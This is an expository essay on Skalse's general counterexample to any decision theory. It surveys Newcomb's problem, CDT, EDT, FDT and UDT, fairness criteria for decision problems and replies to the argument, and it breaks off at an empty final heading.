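# Skalse's general counterexample to any decision theory

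## Comparing decision theories by what their followers earn, 1969 to 2020

A decision theory is a rule that determines which options an agent may take in each decision problem. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that no such rule can be the best one everywhere, because for any theory there is a choice between two boxes in which the followers of some other theory earn more money. Several decision theorists had come to judge a theory by how well its followers do, and Skalse's argument challenges that standard.

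### Newcomb's problem

The standard grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both ("two-boxing") or only the opaque box ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives her a record of 99% correct predictions. She has since left, and the agent's choice cannot change what the boxes contain.

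| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in either column. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) reasons this way, since CDT's rule is to choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain the calculation with a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. The agent finds the point that stands for her action, cuts every link into it, sets it to the action she is considering and works out the consequences. In Newcomb's problem, the cut separates her action from the prediction, so the chance p that the opaque box is full is the same for both options. She compares p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing with p × $1,000,000 +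 $1,000 for two-boxing, and takes both boxes.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the option with the highest expected value, given that you take it. If you take only the opaque box, the predictor has very probably filled it, so the expected value is 99% of $1 million, or $990,000. If you take both boxes, she has very probably left the opaque box empty, so the expected value is only $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

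Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) leads to the same choice for a different reason. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. A follower of FDT therefore takes one box, because when she imagines taking both, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

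Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also leads to one-boxing. It follows the policy that looks best before the agent observes anything, where a policy is a plan that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. Soares and Fallenstein give a blackmail case in which this matters. A blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly will release a computer virus only if he is sure that the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. The virus would otherwise cost the agent $150 million. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a follower of CDT pays. A follower of UDT adopts a policy of refusing, which is best because the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never releases the virus.

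One theory outperforms another in a problem if its followers end up with more. By that measure, EDT outperforms CDT in Newcomb's problem, but CDT outperforms EDT in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a deadly cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and freedom from cancer at $1,000,000. A follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she loses the pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer. A follower of CDT smokes. So does a follower of FDT, since a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's decision. (Some refined versions of EDT permit smoking, but they also lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.) An agent who switched between CDT and EDT depending on the problem would do better than followers of either, which raised the question of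 whether followers of a single theory could do as well.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long challenged two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, restates this challenge as an inference to the best explanation. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT are on average far richer than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. Wells prefers this form because the more obvious argument, that one-boxing has the higher expected return, begs the question, since "expected return" in that sense is just the quantity that EDT tells people to maximise.

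Two-boxers reply that they never had a chance at the million. A well-known version of this reply appears in James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in an early essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In Joyce's version, a psychologist makes the prediction, and the million is either in your bank account or not. Rachel takes the thousand, while Irene refuses it and is a millionaire. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so her account was empty and $1,000 was the most she could get. Rachel readily admits that she wishes she were Irene's type. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and she can do that while still thinking that Irene, with those options, should have taken the thousand too.

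Wells supports the reply with a variant in which the million goes to people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who takes one box every month grows rich even though she gives up $1,000 each time, while a green-eyed agent who takes both boxes stays poor without having made a mistake. Yudkowsky answers that Newcomb's problem is different, because nobody can choose her genes, but Rachel envies Irene only for a choice that Rachel could have made too. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has since defended two-boxers in a different way, arguing that the sign of rationality in the long run is the wealth an agent creates rather than the wealth she has.

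David Lewis, a two-boxer, thought the exchange ended in a standoff. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had concluded that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich if he chooses to. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis asked whether one-boxers had to accept this about their own idea of rationality. He wanted to know whether a predictor could reward people for violating EDT, as Newcomb's predictor seems to reward people for violating CDT.

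Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million if and only if he foresees the subject making the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, the subject knows that the million is there for one-boxers, so one-boxing has the higher expected value and is rational according to EDT, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if the irrational choice is two-boxing. If the two options tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million and two-boxing is better by $1,000, which means they don't tie. Lewis concluded that no such problem is possible. His argument depends on the subject being uncertain what she will do and convinced that the prediction is correct, but it shows that a problem may be impossible if its rewards are defined by a theory's verdict.

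### Fair problems

If Newcomb's problem is rigged against rational people, then earnings in it don't show which decision theory is right, and rigged problems are easy to construct. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A reliable predictor who rewards exactly these people and punishes everyone else will make them rich, but that is no reason to adopt their theory. Anyone comparing theories by earnings must therefore first decide which problems count.

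Yudkowsky and Soares consider it fair to reward or punish agents for what they do, or for a prediction of what they will do, but not for the procedure by which they decide. They write that "Newcomb's predictor doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." She rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. This definition excludes a problem in which a mind reader pays people for being disposed to two-box in some other problem.

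Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, reaches similar conditions by evaluating decision theories as a pharmacist evaluates drugs. A fair trial of a theory assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of thought, and the conditions for reward must make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, we learn as little about CDT as we would about a drug if someone poisoned every patient who received it in a trial.

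A stricter version of the idea calls a decision problem extensional if any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome, regardless of their decision procedures or what was predicted about them. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is extensional, because every one-boxer gets a million dollars and every two-boxer gets a thousand. If the predictor sometimes errs, agents who take the same action get the same outcome only on average.

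None of this would satisfy Rachel, who asks that different agents face the same boxes. Wells holds that we can draw conclusions from earnings only if agents have equal opportunities in this sense. Newcomb's problem fails that test but passes the other two.

For those who accept the distinction between procedures and actions, the ideal decision theory is one whose followers do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares granted that no theory wins in every problem, but they thought that some theory might match or beat all its rivals in the fair ones, if someone could define fairness precisely. They reported that they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

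### Problems built from a theory's own verdict

A forum contributor writing as drnickbone had argued against this ideal five years earlier, in 2012. The target was timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. drnickbone sets aside the obvious kind of cheating, in which Omega, the predictor, checks whether the agent uses TDT and leaves the opaque box empty if so. In drnickbone's problems, Omega never looks at the agent.

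In Problem 1, Omega fills the two Newcomb boxes after simulating a follower of TDT in the same problem, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A real follower of TDT knows that she will decide as the simulation did, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that the million is there, so they take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The margin is only $1,000, but it grows with the amount in the transparent box, and as that amount approaches $1,000,000 the others earn nearly twice as much as the follower of TDT.

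Problem 2 is far more damaging to TDT. An agent may take only one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1 million. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT follower facing this problem and has put the million in the box the follower is least likely to take. If several boxes tie for least likely, the million goes in the lowest-numbered one.

The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10. A real follower of TDT chooses with the same probabilities as the simulated one, so her chance of finding the million is that smallest probability. She cannot improve it by working out which box to open, because the simulated agent would have reasoned the same way and the million would be in a different box. Her best option is to pick at random with equal chances. All ten boxes then tie, the million goes in box 1, and she finds it one time in ten. A follower of CDT or EDT goes through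 the same reasoning, opens box 1 and finds the million every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT follower's chance would fall to one in a thousand, while a follower of CDT or EDT would still always find the million.

The problem looks fair by the usual tests, because the boxes hold the same contents for every agent and whoever opens box 1 gets the million, whatever led her to open it. In drnickbone's version, Omega simulates a follower of one chosen theory, no matter who is playing. If Omega instead simulated the actual player and put the money in a box she wouldn't open, every player would miss it and no theory would gain on another.

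Some readers suspected that this was still discrimination in disguise. They argued that if a variant of TDT differed from the original in some irrelevant detail, so that Omega did not count it as the same theory, its followers would win. Others answered that Omega's opinion plays no part in the set-up. The result depends on whether the agent herself regards the simulated agent as deciding by her own procedure, and if she does, she cannot win either.

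A commenter then noticed that TDT was not essential. Let Omega simulate a follower of any theory "XDT" and hide the prize in the box that she is least likely to take. Her chance is at most 10%, while a follower of another theory, "YDT", with enough computing power can run the same simulation and go straight to the prize. The commenter wondered whether this ruled out a best decision theory altogether, much as Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a complete system of arithmetic. (Skalse uses the same two placeholder names.)

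The discussion lacked a proof that these problems make sense. Omega simulates an agent who faces a problem that itself contains the simulation, and one participant pointed out that being able to describe such a circular problem in ordinary English doesn't guarantee that it has a solution. Lewis's impossible predictor is a good reason to take this worry seriously.

Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, answered it on 10 January 2015 with a version in provability logic, which is propositional logic with an extra symbol meaning "Peano arithmetic proves that". Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. An agent here is a list of sentences, one for each action, exactly one of which is true. A decision problem is a list of outcomes with a blank where the agent goes, and a decision theory is a list of actions with a blank where the problem goes. The problem's formulas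 may refer to the agent's action directly, as one computer program can run another, but the theory's formulas may refer to the problem only inside a "proves that" statement. Fallenstein's agents look for proofs about their world rather than simulate it, because an agent who tried to simulate the whole world that contains her would have to simulate herself simulating it, and would never finish.

Because of this restriction, every theory in this language takes one well-defined action in every problem in the language. *A primer on provability logic* explains the theorem that guarantees this. A formula that refers to itself only within the scope of the "proves that" symbol always has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent.

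Fallenstein could then define an "evil" problem for any theory T:

1. Work out which action T leads to in this very problem.
2. Compare it with the action of the agent who is actually playing.
3. If the two are the same, give her the second-best outcome. If they differ, give her the best.

The theorem guarantees that the first step has an answer. That answer does not depend on who is playing, so the problem is extensional, meaning that two agents who take the same action always get the same outcome. A follower of T gets the second-best outcome by construction, while a follower of a simple rival theory that leads to any other action gets the best.

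Suppose T's rule is "choose action 2 if there is a proof that it brings you the best outcome, and otherwise choose action 1". If there were such a proof, the follower of T would choose action 2. But action 2 would then bring her only the second-best outcome, because T led to it, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. She therefore chooses action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, although anyone else who chooses action 2 gets the best. This avoids the kind of contradiction Lewis found, because her choice depends on what she can prove about the problem and not on everything that is true of it.

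It follows that no theory in this language, including its version of UDT, does best in every extensional problem. The proof does not cover agents who choose at random, for whom the ten boxes are still the better illustration. Fallenstein also proved a positive result for updateless theories under a weaker standard.

One reader objected that the rival wins only because it is allowed to think for longer. On this view, the problem contains a question slightly too hard for the follower of T, and she would do as well as the rival if someone told her the answer. This is a fair account of what she lacks, but thinking for longer would not give her the answer, because the problem depends on the point at which she stops thinking.

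Yudkowsky and Soares discussed a similar problem in a 2017 footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares call this intuitively unfair to Fiona and propose comparing her result with Carl's in the matching game, "act differently from Carl". But they admit they have no general way to find the matching game for a problem. Their own definition of fairness doesn't exclude this problem either, since a player's outcome depends only on what she does. A year later, Greene left open whether any theory does best in all the problems that meet his conditions, but he suspected that none does.

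Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proved a result similar to the ten-box one for a problem with n options. The agent believes that a predictor has put the only reward in a box she is at most 1/n likely to take. Unless she is certain of her own choice, she must therefore think it at least 1 − 1/n likely that she will choose badly. The theorem concerns what an agent expects of her own choice and includes no rival theory whose followers earn more.

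## Skalse's decision problem and the proof built on it, 2021

Skalse's version of the argument needs only two boxes and no predictor. His paper cites neither drnickbone nor Fallenstein. To derive a contradiction, he assumes that there is a theory, XDT, whose followers do at least as well as any other agent in every fair decision problem. He then describes a problem, DP(XDT), in which followers of XDT can do worse than another agent.

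In DP(XDT), an agent must take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Before the agent chooses, someone works out whether XDT permits taking the opaque box in this problem. If it does, they leave the box empty. Otherwise, they put $2,000 in it. The agent knows this rule.

The person who fills the boxes only has to compute what XDT permits, not predict what the agent will do. Skalse points out that this computation must be possible for an agent to use XDT.

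### What the argument assumes

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory permits at least one option in every problem. Ratificationism fails this test because it permits only "ratifiable" options, and some problems have none. *Back to ratificationism?* defines an option as ratifiable if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. In Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow and has perfectly predicted whether he will be in Damascus or in Aleppo. Whichever city he supposes he will choose, Death will be there and he would do better to choose the other, so neither option is ratifiable. Skalse sets ratificationism aside, but accepts a refinement called lexical ratificationism, which permits unratifiable options when there are no others.

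XDT must also give a verdict on a problem whose description mentions that verdict. A description can refer to itself in full by a technique called quining, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use in their definition of FDT. This circularity is harmless if XDT is a procedure that returns a list of permitted options for any problem description, because it will then return one for this description too. But if a theory's verdict has to fit everything that is true of the problem, including the verdict itself, there may be no such verdict, as in Lewis's argument about the impossible predictor.

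Finally, Skalse assumes for the time being that DP(XDT) is fair, since an agent's earnings there depend only on which box she takes.

### The proof

XDT can permit only the transparent box, only the opaque box, or either. In each case, Skalse constructs a rival theory, YDT, whose followers can earn more. If XDT permits a single box, YDT permits only the other one. If XDT permits either box, YDT permits only the transparent one.

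| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of XDT gets | A follower of YDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 ($500 on average if she tosses a fair coin) | $1,000 |

If XDT permits only one box, its followers always earn $1,000 less than followers of YDT. The exact sums don't matter, as long as the transparent box holds some money but less than a full opaque box. If the opaque box could hold $1,000,000 instead of $2,000, a theory that permitted only the transparent box would cost its followers $999,000.

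The last row of the table covers theories that permit more than one option. Most theories permit every option that ties for best. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a recommended option as one whose utility is at least as high as that of every other option.

### A slip in the permissive case

Skalse's treatment of permissive theories contains a slip. He defines S as the set of probabilities with which XDT permits an agent to take the opaque box. If XDT lets her take either box or decide by tossing a coin of any bias, S contains every number from 0 to 1. But when he introduces a follower of XDT, he uses a probability p from S as her chance of taking the transparent box. Later he considers a permissive theory that allows an agent to take the opaque box with certainty, so S contains 1. He writes that the opaque box will then contain $2,000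 and that a follower who takes it does as well as anyone. But the box is empty under his own rule, because XDT permits taking it.

The argument works once the boxes are the right way round. A follower of XDT who takes the opaque box with probability p expects 1,000 × (1 − p) dollars, while a follower of YDT gets $1,000. If XDT requires every follower to take the opaque box with some nonzero probability, they all expect less than a follower of YDT. But if XDT also permits taking the transparent box with certainty, a follower who does so gets $1,000, which is the most anyone can get because the opaque box is empty.

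For a theory of that kind, the proof shows only that following it doesn't guarantee doing as well as everyone else. This is weaker than the result for theories that permit only one box, whose followers all lose. It still refutes the claim Skalse began with, which was about every agent who follows XDT.

### Refined theories and prior beliefs

A defender of a permissive theory might make it stricter. Skalse considers XDT+, which agrees with XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it permits only one choice. (In the paper, XDT+ picks the opaque box, which repeats the earlier slip; XDT+ should pick the transparent one.) Followers of XDT+ earn as much as anyone in DP(XDT). But XDT+ is a new theory, so it has its own problem, DP(XDT+), in which the contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT+ permits.

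A more general refinement doesn't help either. Suppose a theory includes the instruction "in the problem built from this theory, take the transparent box". The opaque box will then hold $2,000, and the theory's followers will miss it. If the instruction is instead to take the opaque box, that box will be empty.

The schema also has to cover theories that give different advice to agents with different beliefs. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes this dependence explicit by including the agent's model of the world, m, in the expected utility formulas. A follower of EDT chooses the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; m), and a follower of CDT chooses the one with the highest E(U(a); m). Here U is her utility, A is her act, and U(a) is the utility she would get if an outside intervention set her act to a.

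Under either rule, what the theory permits depends on the agent's beliefs, so Skalse builds a problem from both a theory ZDT and a set of prior beliefs D. In DP(ZDT, D), the opaque box holds $2,000 if ZDT does not permit an agent with beliefs D to take it, and is empty otherwise. A follower of ZDT who starts with different beliefs may do well in this problem, but the problem built from ZDT and her own beliefs will be bad for her.

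### Followers of EDT, FDT and UDT

Skalse says the schema can be applied to CDT and EDT, but he doesn't work out the results. The results for both theories, and for FDT and UDT, follow from the theories' definitions.

Suppose a follower of EDT faces DP(EDT). She knows that she follows EDT and is certain that she will do only what it permits, but she hasn't yet worked out what that is. If she takes the opaque box, EDT must permit taking it, so the box is empty and she gets nothing. If she takes the transparent box, she gets $1,000. EDT therefore permits only the transparent box, which means that the opaque box holds $2,000 and she gets only $1,000.

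An agent who follows EDT may even realise that the opaque box holds $2,000 and still take the transparent one. Once she is certain that she will take the transparent box, the probability that she takes the opaque one is 0, and Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of EDT ignores acts with probability 0. If she instead starts out certain that she will take the opaque box, EDT ignores the transparent one, so she takes the opaque box. That box is empty in the problem built from EDT and those beliefs, so anyone who takes the transparent box earns $1,000 more than she does.

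This reasoning fails if she thinks her hand might slip. Suppose she has worked out that EDT permits only the transparent box. She could then take the opaque box only by accident, and an accident wouldn't change its contents. She therefore expects $2,000 if she takes it, so EDT favours the opaque box. But if EDT permits the opaque box, that box is empty. An agent who allows for slips and knows what EDT permits therefore has no consistent set of beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with a cosmic ray that very rarely makes an agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise do. In their example, an agent who follows EDT takes $1 instead of $100, because she believes she would take the $100 only if the ray had struck her, and she would then have to pay $1,000 for a check-up.

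A follower of FDT has no such difficulty with slips. In DP(FDT), she compares what would happen if her decision procedure chose one box or the other, knowing that the person who filled the boxes worked out the result of the same procedure. She gets nothing if the result is "opaque", because the opaque box is then empty, and $1,000 if it is "transparent". She therefore takes the transparent box and leaves $2,000 in the opaque one. A 1% chance of grabbing the wrong box doesn't change her choice, since her expected earnings are then $10 for "opaque" and $1,010 for "transparent".

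UDT gives the same answer. Everyone in this problem sees the same boxes and knows the same rule, so a policy is a choice of box. Taking the opaque box as a policy earns nothing, while taking the transparent one earns $1,000.

### Followers of CDT

Under CDT, the agent's choice depends on q, the probability she assigns to the opaque box being full. Her choice doesn't affect the contents, so she uses the same q for both options. The opaque box is worth 2,000q dollars to her and the transparent one $1,000, so she prefers the opaque box if q is above 1/2 and the transparent one if q is below 1/2.

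If q is below 1/2, CDT permits only the transparent box, so the opaque box holds $2,000 that she doesn't get. If q is above 1/2, CDT permits only the opaque box, so that box is empty and she gets nothing. If q is exactly 1/2, CDT permits either box, so the opaque box is again empty. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin in this case, her expected payoff is $500, while an agent who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

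These results assume that she acts on the q she starts with. But she knows the rule, so she can use CDT's verdict to work out whether the opaque box is full. If CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box is full and q should be 1. But when q is 1, CDT permits only the opaque box, so that box is empty and q should be 0, and CDT again permits only the transparent box. A follower of CDT faces a similar loop in Death in Damascus, since whichever city she expects to be in, she would rather be in the other.

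How the loop ends depends on the version of CDT. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* applies an "unadorned" version to Death in Damascus and similar problems, alongside Brian Skyrms' deliberation dynamics, in which an agent revises her probabilities as she notices which option she favours. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways out for Carl, their follower of CDT, in Death in Damascus. He could:

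- keep a false belief about where he is going
- go on revising his beliefs until Death arrives
- stop after some number of rounds and act on the beliefs he has then
- settle into a state of uncertainty in which both cities look equally good.

James Joyce recommends the last of these. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000, so Carl ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay.

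None of these ways out helps a follower of CDT in DP(CDT). If she acts on a false belief about the opaque box, she takes the wrong box. If she never stops revising, she never reaches the verdict that Skalse's argument assumes. If she stops after ten rounds, the person filling the boxes can work through the same ten rounds and fill or empty the opaque box accordingly.

If she settles at q = 1/2, CDT permits taking either box. The opaque box is then empty because CDT permits taking it, whichever box she takes. Her uncertainty is therefore less defensible than that of Carl, who cannot tell where Death will be because that depends on where he ends up.

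A stricter version of CDT might require q to match what is in the box. No value of q does, so this version has no verdict in DP(CDT) and Skalse's proof doesn't apply to it. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer derive a similar contradiction for an agent who knows every logical truth and faces a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

### A different bad problem for each theory

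Every theory loses to a rival in some decision problem, but it does not follow that they all lose in the same one. DP(XDT) does not make every theory lose, because one of its two boxes holds more money and no agent can do better than one that takes that box.

The result also does not mean that YDT is a better theory than XDT. Suppose YDT is the rule "always take the opaque box". Its followers earn $2,000 in DP(EDT), while followers of EDT earn $1,000. But in DP(YDT) the opaque box is empty, so followers of YDT get nothing, while followers of EDT infer that the box is empty and take the $1,000.

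EDT and FDT each do better on the problem built from the other. A follower of FDT who faces DP(EDT) can work out that EDT permits only the transparent box. Her own decision doesn't change what EDT permits, so she takes the $2,000. A follower of EDT who faces DP(FDT) can reason the same way about FDT, so she also takes the $2,000. Each earns twice as much as a follower of the theory that the problem was built from.

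A forum post, *ldt and everything else can be irrational*, reaches a conclusion of the same form through a bargaining game. ("LDT" is logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and UDT.) Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named, and otherwise they get nothing. Suppose an agent always names $1 when she faces a rock with "$9" painted on it. Against a copy of herself, she can expect at most $5 by symmetry, but the rock would get $9 in her place. An agent who doesn't always name $1 against the rock does badly in a different problem, the game against the rock itself, where anyone who always names $1 earns more on average.

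Commenters called this a "no free lunch" theorem for decision theory, but one objected that the game is unfair because the opponent may respond to how a player arrives at her number. In the post, the opponent yields to a natural rock but not to a robot built to name $9. In DP(XDT), the boxes have the same contents for every player.

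## Skalse's three replies to his own argument

Skalse considers three replies to his own argument: DP(XDT) may be an unfair problem, followers of XDT and YDT may not be facing the same problem, or XDT may be right even though its followers earn less. He sees no obvious grounds for calling the problem unfair, but thinks either of the other replies might work.

### Is the problem unfair?

Anyone who wants to exclude DP(XDT) needs a principle for doing so. Every player can choose the better box, so the problem is not unwinnable. It also differs from plainly unfair problems such as Greene's, in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT. The demon has to find out which theory each agent follows, but whoever fills the boxes in DP(XDT) does not need to know anything about the player.

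Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box, but one of its followers takes the opaque box by accident. She gets $2,000, just as a follower of YDT would. Greene's demon, by contrast, would kill a follower of CDT whatever she did.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) nevertheless cite Skalse in a footnote about problems like Greene's. They argue that no theory can earn the most under all circumstances, because any theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards agents "simply for using" the rival. Skalse denies that DP(XDT) does this, but they cite him only with a "cf.", and DP(XDT) would support their conclusion at least as well. They want to show that CDT makes agents lose money voluntarily, and they add that problems like Greene's don't do this to anyone. Neither does DP(XDT), where the worst result is to leave with nothing.

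Followers of XDT also can't use the two-boxers' defence in Newcomb's problem, that they never had a chance at the million. Oesterheld and Conitzer summarise Joyce's version as the claim that CDT makes the best of the situation if we hold fixed whether the money is in the box. A two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than she would have by taking one box, whatever the opaque box contains. In DP(XDT), the contents of the boxes and the effects of each choice are the same for every player. With those contents held fixed, a follower of a theory that permits only one box leaves with $1,000 less than she could have had. Skalse adds that nobody has to predict the player in DP(XDT), so it also avoids the objection some people make to Newcomb's problem, that nobody could predict choices so accurately.

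Another complaint, which a reader made about Fallenstein's similar problem, is that the winner's only advantage is more time to think, and that the loser would do equally well if she were told what her rival decides. But a follow-up comment describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which telling her doesn't help. The predictor fills the opaque box if a follower of UDT would take only that box after hearing that a follower of CDT takes both. A follower of UDT who hears this still takes only the opaque box, because it would be empty if she took both, and she gets $1,000,000. The follower of CDT takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

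The winner in DP(EDT) doesn't need to think, since the rule "always take the opaque box" is enough. A tip that the opaque box is full would help a follower of EDT, but only if she alone receives it and the person filling the boxes doesn't account for it. If the tip is part of the problem, that person must work out what EDT permits an agent who has heard it. Such an agent would ordinarily take the $2,000, so the box would have to be empty and the tip would be false.

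*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, argues that we can set unfair problems aside because they cancel out. If one trickster gives $1,000,000 to followers of CDT, we can imagine another who gives it to followers of FDT. As long as we give both problems the same weight, neither theory gains. The post therefore lets predictors simulate what an agent does but not find out which theory she follows.

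DP(XDT) doesn't break that rule, but the advantages cancel in a similar way. Followers of EDT do better in DP(FDT), and followers of FDT do better by the same amount in DP(EDT). This is a good reason not to prefer either theory over the other on the basis of these two problems. But it doesn't make either problem unfair, and anyone who gives this reply accepts that neither theory does best in both.

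A defender of XDT could ban every problem that mentions XDT, but the ban protects XDT by definition. A similar move came up in the discussion of *ldt and everything else can be irrational*, where the troublesome game is played against a follower of LDT. One participant replied that if games against followers of LDT don't count, then followers of LDT shouldn't be among the competitors either.

Other people can also define fairness in a way that suits them. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair by some reasonable definitions, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful option, and an option's usefulness depends on what it causes. A two-boxer who accepts this argument can dismiss the problem that one-boxers rely on most.

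### Do the two agents face the same problem?

Skalse's next answer is that followers of XDT and YDT are facing different problems, even though they have the same boxes in front of them. He distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and the same available actions, each action has the same consequences, and corresponding outcomes have the same utilities.
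- They are experientially equivalent if the agents make the same observations before they decide.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

Situations equivalent in one of these ways are usually equivalent in the others, but DP(XDT) is an exception. Suppose both players in the version built from EDT know which theory they follow. They see the same $1,000 and closed box and know the same rule, so their situations are physically and experientially equivalent.

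But their beliefs differ. The follower of EDT is certain that the opaque box is empty if she takes it, while the follower of YDT, whose choice is not evidence about what EDT permits, is certain that it is full. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, then these two face different problems, and Skalse's proof does not show that YDT outperforms EDT in any single problem.

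Skalse points out a drawback of this answer. Suppose a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT face Newcomb's problem, and each can predict her own choice. The follower of EDT expects to take only the opaque box and infers that it is full, while the follower of CDT expects to take both boxes and infers that the opaque one is empty. Because their beliefs differ, by this standard they are facing different problems. One-boxers can then no longer argue against two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich. Skalse notes that agents who cannot predict their own choices could still be facing the same problem.

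Two-boxers might welcome that result, since they have always said that the two groups have different opportunities. But the requirement is much stricter if we take it literally. Suppose a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT only have to choose between $1 and $2 in plain view. If they know which theories they follow, their beliefs still don't match, because they give different answers to the question "Do I follow EDT?"

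A defender of XDT could relax the requirement and count only beliefs about what the boxes hold, given each choice. The two players in DP(EDT) would still face different problems, because they disagree about what the opaque box holds if they take it. In Newcomb's problem, though, two agents who trust the predictor can agree that the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if they take only that box, and 1% likely if they take both. They can agree on this even when they expect to choose differently, as long as they think the predictor would have foreseen a change of mind.

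This would rescue the comparison between EDT and CDT, but a follower of CDT has no reason to accept it. She bases her decision on the overall probability that the box is full, which she and the follower of EDT disagree about once each has predicted her own choice.

Skalse doesn't consider what happens in DP(XDT) if the agents don't know which decision theory they follow. His proof doesn't require them to know, so the result should still hold, and a small example suggests that it does.

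Let YDT permit whichever box EDT doesn't. One agent follows EDT and another follows YDT, but neither knows this about herself. Each thinks it 80% likely that she follows EDT and 20% likely that she follows YDT. Neither has worked out which box EDT permits, and both consider the two answers equally likely. From either agent's point of view, there are two ways in which she could end up taking the opaque box:

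- She follows EDT, and EDT permits the opaque box, so the box is empty. The probability of this is 80% × 50% = 40%.
- She follows YDT, and EDT permits only the transparent box, so the opaque box is full. The probability of this is 20% × 50% = 10%.

The probability that the opaque box is full, given that she takes it, is therefore 10 in 50, or 20%, so taking it is worth $400 to her. The transparent box is worth $1,000, so under EDT an agent with these beliefs must take that one. The person filling the boxes works this out and puts $2,000 in the opaque box. The follower of EDT gets $1,000 and the follower of YDT gets $2,000.

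If both agents instead think it only 20% likely that they follow EDT, they value the opaque box at $1,600. EDT then permits taking only the opaque box, which is therefore empty. The follower of EDT gets nothing and the follower of YDT gets $1,000. In both versions, the two agents share the same beliefs and their situations are equivalent in all three of Skalse's senses, but the follower of EDT still earns $1,000 less.

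The example requires that neither agent notices how she is reasoning, since an agent who noticed she was applying EDT would learn which theory she follows. A defender of EDT can fairly object that such ignorant agents are a poor test of a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares require accurate beliefs in a fair problem, and Greene also assumes unlimited powers of thought. But agents who know themselves that well never have exactly the same beliefs if they follow different theories, so the strict requirement would leave no problem in which to compare them.

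### Can XDT be right even though it earns less?

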